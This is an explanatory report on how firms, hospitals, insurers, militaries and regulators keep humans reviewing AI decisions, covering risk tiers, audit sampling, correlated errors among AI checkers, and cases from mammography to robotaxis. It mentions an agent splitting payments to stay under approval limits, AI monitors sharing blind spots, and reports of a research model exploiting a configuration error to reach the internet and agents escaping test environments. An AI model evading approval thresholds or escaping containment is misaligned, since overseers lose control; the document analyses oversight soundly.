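In the approval scheme that Huang and Zhou describe, fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the safest ones, and a person decides on everything else. The firm classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Huang and Zhou warn that the scheme depends on how accurately the firm classifies actions.

Suppose 10 of the 10,000 daily actions are dangerous and the classifier puts nine of them among the riskiest 100. The other goes into the lower tier, where the random sample includes a dangerous action about once every 50 days. Doubling the sample would add 6.6 hours of review a day and still miss 96 percent of the dangerous actions in that tier. If the classifier recognized 99 percent of dangerous actions, one would reach the lower tier every ten days instead of every day. Improving the classifier may therefore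 prevent more harm than spending the same money on more audits.

An agent, or an attacker who controls one, can also exploit fixed tiers. If payments above $1,000 need approval, the agent can send $9,000 without it by making ten payments of $900. The firm can prevent this by limiting the total as well as each payment.

Medical laboratories have long used a form of risk-tiered review called autoverification. Software releases a test result without human review if the value falls within set limits, the analyzer reports no fault and the result hasn't changed implausibly since the patient's last test. Staff review the rest. These rules work well against errors that produce strange values, but they miss errors that produce plausible ones, as when somebody swaps two patients' tubes and a sick patient gets a normal result. Similar rules would also miss AI errors that look plausible.

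Clinical trials have also moved away from full checking. Sponsors traditionally sent monitors to hospitals to compare the trial data with patients' records, often value by value. In 2013 guidance, the FDA encouraged sponsors to focus on the most important data and to use central statistical checks more. These checks can reveal problems that a person reading one record at a time would miss. If a hospital invents blood pressure readings and enters them in both the trial data and the patients' records, the two will match, but the readings may vary much less than those from other hospitals. A firm could likewise compare thousands of its agents' actions to find patterns that no single approval request would show.

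Lawyers can estimate what sorting misses with an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, software may rank a million or more documents by relevance, so that lawyers read only the highest-ranked ones. They can then test the ranking by reading a random sample of the discarded documents. Suppose they have found 18,000 relevant documents and discarded a million, and a sample of 3,000 discarded documents contains 6 relevant ones, or 0.2 percent. This suggests that they missed about 2,000 and found 90 percent of all the relevant documents. Because the sample contains only 6 relevant documents, the true share found could plausibly be from 81 to 96 percent.

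If the lawyers had found only 2,000 relevant documents, the same 0.2 percent would mean they had missed half. A low error rate in a firm's lower-risk tier can be misleading for the same reason. In the example with 10,000 actions, if 5 percent of the riskiest 100 are wrong, that tier has 5 errors a day while the "safe" tier has 10.

### Breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned women to this standard procedure or to one in which AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists saw the scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or more.

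*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reported the workload for the first 80,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), reported the final results for about 106,000. Its main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

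| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists, first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found a larger share of the cancers. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer with AI to 18 percent more. The upper end is just within the 20 percent increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate.

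The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from the AI's help in reading them. It also reduced human checks from two to one but never removed them entirely. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports estimates from a separate study of what would happen if nobody read the scans with the lowest AI scores. Skipping the lowest 60 percent of scans would miss none of the cancers that screening had found, skipping 70 percent would miss 0.3 percent of them, and skipping 80 percent would miss 2.6 percent.

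In a group of 100,000 women with 500 such cancers, leaving 70,000 scans unread would miss one or two cancers, while leaving 80,000 unread would miss 13. The extra 10,000 unread scans would account for 11 or 12 of those missed cancers, or about one per 870 scans. An average over all 80,000 would hide this rise, so a programme considering leaving more scans unread should look at how many cancers it would miss in the additional scans, not at the average.

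Results from routine screening are consistent with the trial's. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists in Denmark's national programme did 33.5 percent less reading with AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. The comparison was not randomized, so other changes may have contributed.

Breast screening is unusually well suited to this kind of review. The scans are similar, and many missed cancers are found within two years, so researchers can count the errors. A firm whose agents write contracts, by contrast, may never learn which unreviewed ones were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that evidence of AI's benefit is strongest for perceptual tasks in breast screening and colonoscopy.

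### Giving each case to AI or to a doctor

The MASAI radiologists used the AI's scores while reading. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that doctors can use such help badly. They had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. They did better with the predictions when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain.

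The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same X-ray. Access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their diagnoses.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the cheapest way to handle each X-ray, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), the cheapest approach was to let the AI decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. As that cost rose, more cases went to radiologists, but never more than about 51 percent, and radiologists worked without the AI's prediction in most of those. The AI alone made better decisions than radiologists on the other 49 percent, so there was no reason to involve a radiologist in those cases even when errors were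 very costly.

The division that gave the best diagnoses also saved about half of the radiologists' time. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test. They used an AI system from 2019, so the best division with a current system could be quite different.

MASAI's results may differ because its radiologists used the AI differently. They were told to call back women whose scans the AI rated in the riskiest 1 percent unless the result was obviously a false positive, which made the AI harder to ignore. MASAI also did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's performance.

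### Testing a rule before relying on it

A firm also needs evidence that its rule for skipping review is safe. Cho and Sun (2026) developed a method for this in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. In their case study, one AI model answered questions about financial reports. A stronger model scored each answer from 0 to 1 and suggested corrections, for up to ten rounds. The firm releases the first answer whose score reaches a set threshold. If none does, a person handles the question.

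The method works in four steps:

1. The firm chooses the largest share of released answers that may be wrong, here 5 percent, and how confident it wants to be, here 90 percent.
2. Experts check a number of answers that the AI checker has passed.
3. A statistical test rejects every combination of threshold and number of rounds that the experts' verdicts do not show to be safe. The test is stricter when there are more combinations, since one of them might otherwise pass by luck.
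4. The firm uses the remaining combination that releases the most answers, or keeps sending everything to people if none remains.

Cho and Sun compared this with simple rules that trust the AI checker after several high scores in a row. Their results on 1,000 new questions were:

| Rule | Expert checks beforehand | Answers released without review | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
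| Cho and Sun's method | 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 3,000 | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| Cho and Sun's method | 5,000 | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 in a row | None | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | None | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | None | 1.3% | 0% |

Every row used the same AI. With 1,000 expert checks, the method approved a rule in only 3 of 30 trial runs. With 5,000, it approved one in at least 29, nearly always the same rule, which released 25 percent of the answers without review. That rule had been safe all along, and the extra checks provided enough evidence to use it. If a check takes as long as a review, the firm recovers the time spent on 5,000 checks after about 20,000 questions.

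The firm needs many more checks when the AI's true error rate is only slightly below the limit. In simulations, it needed 600 checks when the rate was 5 percentage points below the limit and 16,300 when it was 1 point below. Cho and Sun also proved that no amount of extra AI output can replace these human verdicts. A more reliable AI therefore saves experts time on checking even before the firm starts using it.

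The guarantee covers the share of wrong answers, not the harm they do, so a disastrous error counts the same as a trivial one. It also holds only while the AI models and the kind of question stay the same, so a firm that replaces a model has to pay for new checks. The case study used corrected benchmark answers instead of expert verdicts, so it did not test what happens when experts make mistakes.

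### AI checkers with the same blind spots

An AI checker can read all 10,000 actions, as the automated reviewers in coding agents do. People may still need to check a sample, because the AI checker may miss the agent's errors if both misunderstand the same things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model was used to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A firm that uses a stronger AI checker to estimate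 its agent's error rate will therefore tend to underestimate it.

Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is

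n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

For these three judges, that is only 1.4. Ten weaker judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth 3.5.

To see the effect on safety, suppose each of two checkers misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 percent. If the correlation is 0.56, both miss

0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9,

or about 6 percent. A firm that assumed independence would expect one-sixth as many dangerous actions to get through as actually would.

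Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong reference. Judging chatbot answers also differs from spotting a dangerous command, so the correlation could be higher or lower for commands. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap between two different kinds of AI judge, and passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

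Choosing a checker from another company may not solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between models from the same company. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models, but the small models were much less accurate. On one test, a majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly below the 93.3 percent for the best three leading models alone. On another test, the mixed group did better, scoring 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent.

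People may share some of these blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were less likely to refuse the dangerous commands that auto mode missed than the ones it blocked. A human audit of actions that an AI checker has approved could therefore miss many of the same errors. Checks that don't rely on judging the action can help catch those errors. For example, a firm can compare the payments an agent reports with the bank's records, which would expose a missing or duplicate payment even if it had looked reasonable to every reviewer.

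## Decisions with high stakes that cannot be undone

If an audit finds that an AI agent has refunded the wrong customer, the firm can correct the error, but if the agent caused a death, the audit can only help prevent another. A person must therefore check an irreversible action before it happens, which always delays the action.

### When large losses protect review

Under the break-even rule, the most serious decisions should be the last ones people stop reviewing because of cost, since a larger potential loss justifies reviewing even a more reliable AI. In practice, four conditions can weaken this protection.

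People other than the decision-maker may bear the loss from a wrong decision. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a treatment keeps the money, while the patient gets sicker or goes into debt.

The loss may also be more than the decision-maker can pay. Suppose a company with $5 million in assets takes an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $50,000, but the company can lose at most $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $500. It would save money by skipping a $2,000 review, even if the review would prevent the harm. Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer charged more for unreviewed work.

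Waiting for human review can also do harm. If review prevents errors that would kill one emergency patient in 1,000, but the wait kills two in 1,000, dropping the review saves lives. People who want to remove a check for other reasons can also use this argument, so it needs evidence of how much harm the delay does.

Finally, failures may be too rare to measure. A hospital that makes 1,000 decisions a year, with a fatal error in one of every 100,000, can expect one such error per century, so it cannot tell from its own record whether a reviewer is preventing deaths. Regulators still require a second pilot on airliners despite this difficulty, but a hospital manager under pressure to cut costs may conclude that the reviewer does nothing.

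### Prescriptions and diagnoses without a doctor

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. A chatbot asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. If the system finds no problem, it can send the renewal directly to a pharmacy (Medical Economics, 2026). State and federal laws do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled that it would not intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

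Doctronic's low price gives it a strong reason to stop using doctors. A renewal costs $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with a physician, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. If a doctor costs $120 an hour, two minutes of their time would cost the full $4.

Fortune (2026) reported that under the plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act alone in that class, and 10 percent of renewals after that. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, describes the later checks differently in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, saying that doctors review the next 1,000 patients' cases retrospectively.

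Even 250 correct renewals in a row would rule out only error rates above about 1.2 percent. If one renewal in 5,000 were dangerous, a batch of 250 would have about a 5 percent chance of including one. Checking the batch is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults, such as misreading a dose, but it would probably miss rare and serious errors.

Utah has limited the harm an error can do. The AI cannot start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs, and each renewal lasts at most 90 days, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The trial covers about 190 drugs, most of which Mello considers low risk. Doctronic also excluded all injectable drugs, although its co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add some later.

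Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months:

| AI's recommendation | Share of requests | What reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | The first doctor agreed in 91% of cases, and at least one of two doctors in 97% |
| Send to a clinician | 28% | 69% of these referrals were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious |

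The 97 percent figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first doctor did not approve, so a second opinion could only raise the AI's score. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review.

Doctronic says many referrals were too cautious and that it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce delays for patients, but the earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about the AI's safety, since doctors reviewed a more cautious version.

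Delay is a concern because a patient who cannot renew a blood pressure drug may stop taking it. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, and about 30 percent of that problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Those are a company's figures for the whole country, and about three months into the trial, the Utah Office of AI Policy said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

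Despite the pressure to cut costs, doctors still approved every renewal as of August 2026. Doctronic had reported no serious safety incidents when the state published its three-month update. The state's medical licensing board nevertheless called for the trial's suspension in April, having learned of it only after the system went live. Officials kept the trial going and set up a joint working group with the board.

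Utah has meanwhile approved other trials. By October it had four, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Slides that officials prepared for the licensing board mention about 40 further proposals (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*). Mello warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI in health care can quickly lead to many more uses than planned.

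Legion's AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's agreement suspends some enforcement of licensing rules but leaves the company liable if it harms a patient. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Liability and insurance give these companies a reason to keep useful checks, although Mello notes that courts have not yet settled who pays when a medical AI makes a mistake.

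Some diagnostic devices already work without a doctor. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. No clinician has to interpret the image, whereas a radiologist still read every scan in the Swedish breast screening trial. Based on the device's result, a primary care clinic either refers the patient to an eye specialist or tests again in 12 months.

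In its main trial of 900 patients, the device correctly identified about 87 percent of people with the disease and 90 percent of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it would refer 87 of them to specialists, along with about 90 healthy people, and tell the other 13 to come back in a year. The specialists catch most of the false alarms, but nobody checks the patients the device clears.

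The missed cases are a serious gap, but the disease usually progresses slowly enough for next year's test to catch some of them. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, so the alternative to the device is often no examination. The FDA required a clinical trial before the device could work alone, whereas Utah is collecting much of its evidence while patients use the service.

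### Removing the driver from robotaxis

A robotaxi company saves little on labor while it pays a safety driver in each car. If the driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, the driver adds $2 to the cost of each mile. Removing the driver is much of the point of the business, but a driving mistake can kill someone.

Uber reduced human oversight of its self-driving test cars in 2017, when it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. In March 2018 one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone at the time. The National Transportation Safety Board criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for failing to deal with automation complacency. One person was still there to catch the car's mistakes, but the job had become long, uneventful monitoring, which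 people do badly.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare Uber with three other companies and argue that the safer ones did better commercially:

| Company | What it did with safety drivers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Opened rides without them to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to other cities | Became the leading American robotaxi company |
| Cruise | Removed them from cars in San Francisco | Lost its California driverless permit in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
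| Tesla | Began some rides in Austin with no monitor in the car in January 2026 | Still supervised most rides in early 2026 |
| Uber | Kept one in each test car | Sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 |

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. Cruise provides the best evidence. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle hit her. California suspended the company's permit, partly because Cruise had not been open about the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Regulators could punish the company only because they found out what had happened.

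Four companies are too few to show that markets reward safety in general. Waymo also had Alphabet's money and many years of development, which would have helped it whatever its attitude to risk. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* predicts that driverless car companies will cut corners if they face too little regulation. This fits much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since they give the threat of losing a license as one reason companies behaved well.

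Tesla's record fits the simple cost argument less well than expected. Electrek reported that in early 2026 Tesla charged $1.99 per kilometer, compared with Waymo's $5.72, while still using supervisors or trailing safety vehicles for most rides. When Tesla removed the monitor from some Austin cars, InsideEVs reported that another car appeared to follow at least one of them. A company with plenty of money can pay for human checks for a long time if it fears the consequences of a crash.

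Waymo has the best evidence for removing the driver. It reports that in 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent. This implies that its cars were in about 185 such crashes, or 0.7 per million miles. At $2 a mile, even safety drivers who prevented all of these crashes would cost about $2.9 million per crash prevented. Many of the injuries are minor, and a safety driver could do little when another car runs into a Waymo, so paying for safety drivers would be hard to justify on these figures.

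Deaths are harder to compare. The United States has a little more than one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would lead to about three. A comparison based on so few deaths could easily mislead, and Waymo's figures come from the company itself. But waiting for conclusive evidence about deaths could allow injuries that driverless cars would have prevented. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* argued that resistance to these cars was causing deaths.

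Waymo introduces driverless operation in steps. When it announced driverless operation in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, it planned to carry only employees at first. Remote staff can suggest a route to a stuck car, but they do not drive it. Their help is useful when a car has stopped safely and can wait, but it cannot prevent a collision that will happen in half a second.

### Insurance claims denied in seconds

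In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments Cigna considered appropriate for it. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches.

Cigna replied that the program used simple sorting, not AI, that it sped up payment, and that it applied to treatment patients had already received. A patient could therefore appeal a wrong decision and recover the money, but ProPublica found that Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal. If a reviewer wrongly denies a claim and the patient pays the bill, the insurer saves money and has no financial reason to review claims more carefully.

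This is a clear case of cost pressure. Five minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour would have added $12.50 to the cost of each decision, or $3.75 million for 300,000 claims. A careful doctor would also have approved some of the claims, which would have cost Cigna even more.

The stakes are higher when an insurer refuses care that a patient has not yet received. In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for elderly patients' stays in nursing homes. UnitedHealth said the tool did not make coverage decisions. The news site STAT reported that managers at its subsidiary had told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm predicted. Staff with that target would have had little freedom to disagree with the algorithm, even if they studied every case carefully.

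Several states then passed laws to keep people in these decisions:

- California has required since January 2025 that a licensed physician or other qualified professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary.
- Texas has barred insurers since September 2025 from using an automated system to make such refusals on its own.
- An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment.

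Requiring a doctor to make the decision would not by itself have stopped Cigna's practice, because doctors already signed the refusals. Arizona's wording addresses batch approval more directly. Regulators could enforce it by checking how long each review took and how often doctors disagreed with the software.

### Weapons and nuclear decisions

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported on Lavender, an Israeli military system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

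According to these officers, the army allowed them to rely on Lavender after an audit of several hundred randomly chosen targets found it about 90 percent accurate. An error rate of about 10 percent is very high for a decision to kill someone. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked about 3,700. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

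Reviewers' pay can hardly explain why checks lasted only 20 seconds. Suppose an analyst spent an hour on each target, at a cost of $100, and caught 80 percent of errors. At an error rate of 10 percent, the army would have prevented one mistaken target for every $1,250 it spent on review. The officers instead described constant pressure to produce more targets quickly. The people an error would kill also had no say in how carefully anyone checked. Secrecy makes the officers' account hard to verify, and it kept outsiders from objecting while the reported practice continued.

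The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect ships from incoming missiles. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond, so requiring a person to approve each shot could lead to deaths.

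On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should maintain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Paying people to make these decisions costs almost nothing compared with the damage from a nuclear war, so neither country has a reason to replace them to save on labor. The need for speed might give them a reason, because a land-based missile can travel between the two countries in about half an hour, and leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning.

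The statement is not binding and includes no means of verification. It covers the final decision, but a leader would base that decision on earlier steps that AI could carry out, such as detecting a launch and estimating its target. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because it showed so few of them. A leader who received only an AI's conclusion might not have that information, like a reviewer who checks only the last output in a chain of AI steps.

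### Reviews that OpenAI has added

Some companies are adding human checks as their AI becomes more capable. OpenAI now requires a model and its safeguards to pass one safety review before the model moves from research to employee use and another before public release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026).

The policy followed serious failures. A July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable models. After a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of those models from September 20 to October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

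OpenAI acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases. It held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is evidence against the claim that competition always removes checks that delay releases. Reviewing a model before release also takes far less human time per action than having a person approve an agent's actions as it works. If a review takes 1,000 hours of staff time and the released model then takes a billion actions, the review adds less than a hundredth of a second of human time to each action. Automated monitors watch most of what the model does after release.

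In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI proposed requiring a structured safety document before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Several senior managers would review the document, and each could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Safety would also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for training.

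Another of OpenAI's guidelines would pause a training run automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. An inattentive person would then cause a delay instead of an irreversible action, whereas in the drone experiment with the 30-second veto, the weapon fired if the operator did nothing. The pause can be expensive, so the company also has an incentive to keep someone on duty.

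OpenAI still judges its own models, and it has a commercial interest in releasing them. Outside reviewers could make its decisions more credible, but they need enough access to find problems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. California also wants a court to order safeguards, according to EconoTimes, which reported that the state had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments.

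### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants, assess credit or form part of a medical device. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, overrule its output and stop it. The Act also requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

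When a system identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work. In most other uses, a person must be able to intervene but does not have to approve each decision.

The EU originally planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even on the original timetable, Article 14 would have applied for only four months by December 2026, so its effect on how carefully people review AI is still unknown.

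Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, the law allows it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human review and contest the decision.

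Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies have an incentive to add token human review. European data protection authorities have said that an employee's involvement avoids the restriction only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a credit agency can be subject to Article 22 even when a bank employee signs the final letter.

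Courts have sometimes examined whether the people who signed off on automated decisions had meaningfully reviewed them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. The drivers had to go to court to establish this, and few people who lose a job or a loan will do the same.

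Evidence from public agencies is also discouraging. Starting in 2014, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only about 0.6 percent of cases. They said they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors, though the low rate could also mean that the software was usually right. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against it.

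In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. Green also argues that a legal requirement for human review can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift blame to the employee who approved its output. He proposes requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they use an algorithm. A hospital or insurer could do this by planting known errors among its reviewers' cases and publishing the share that reviewers catch.
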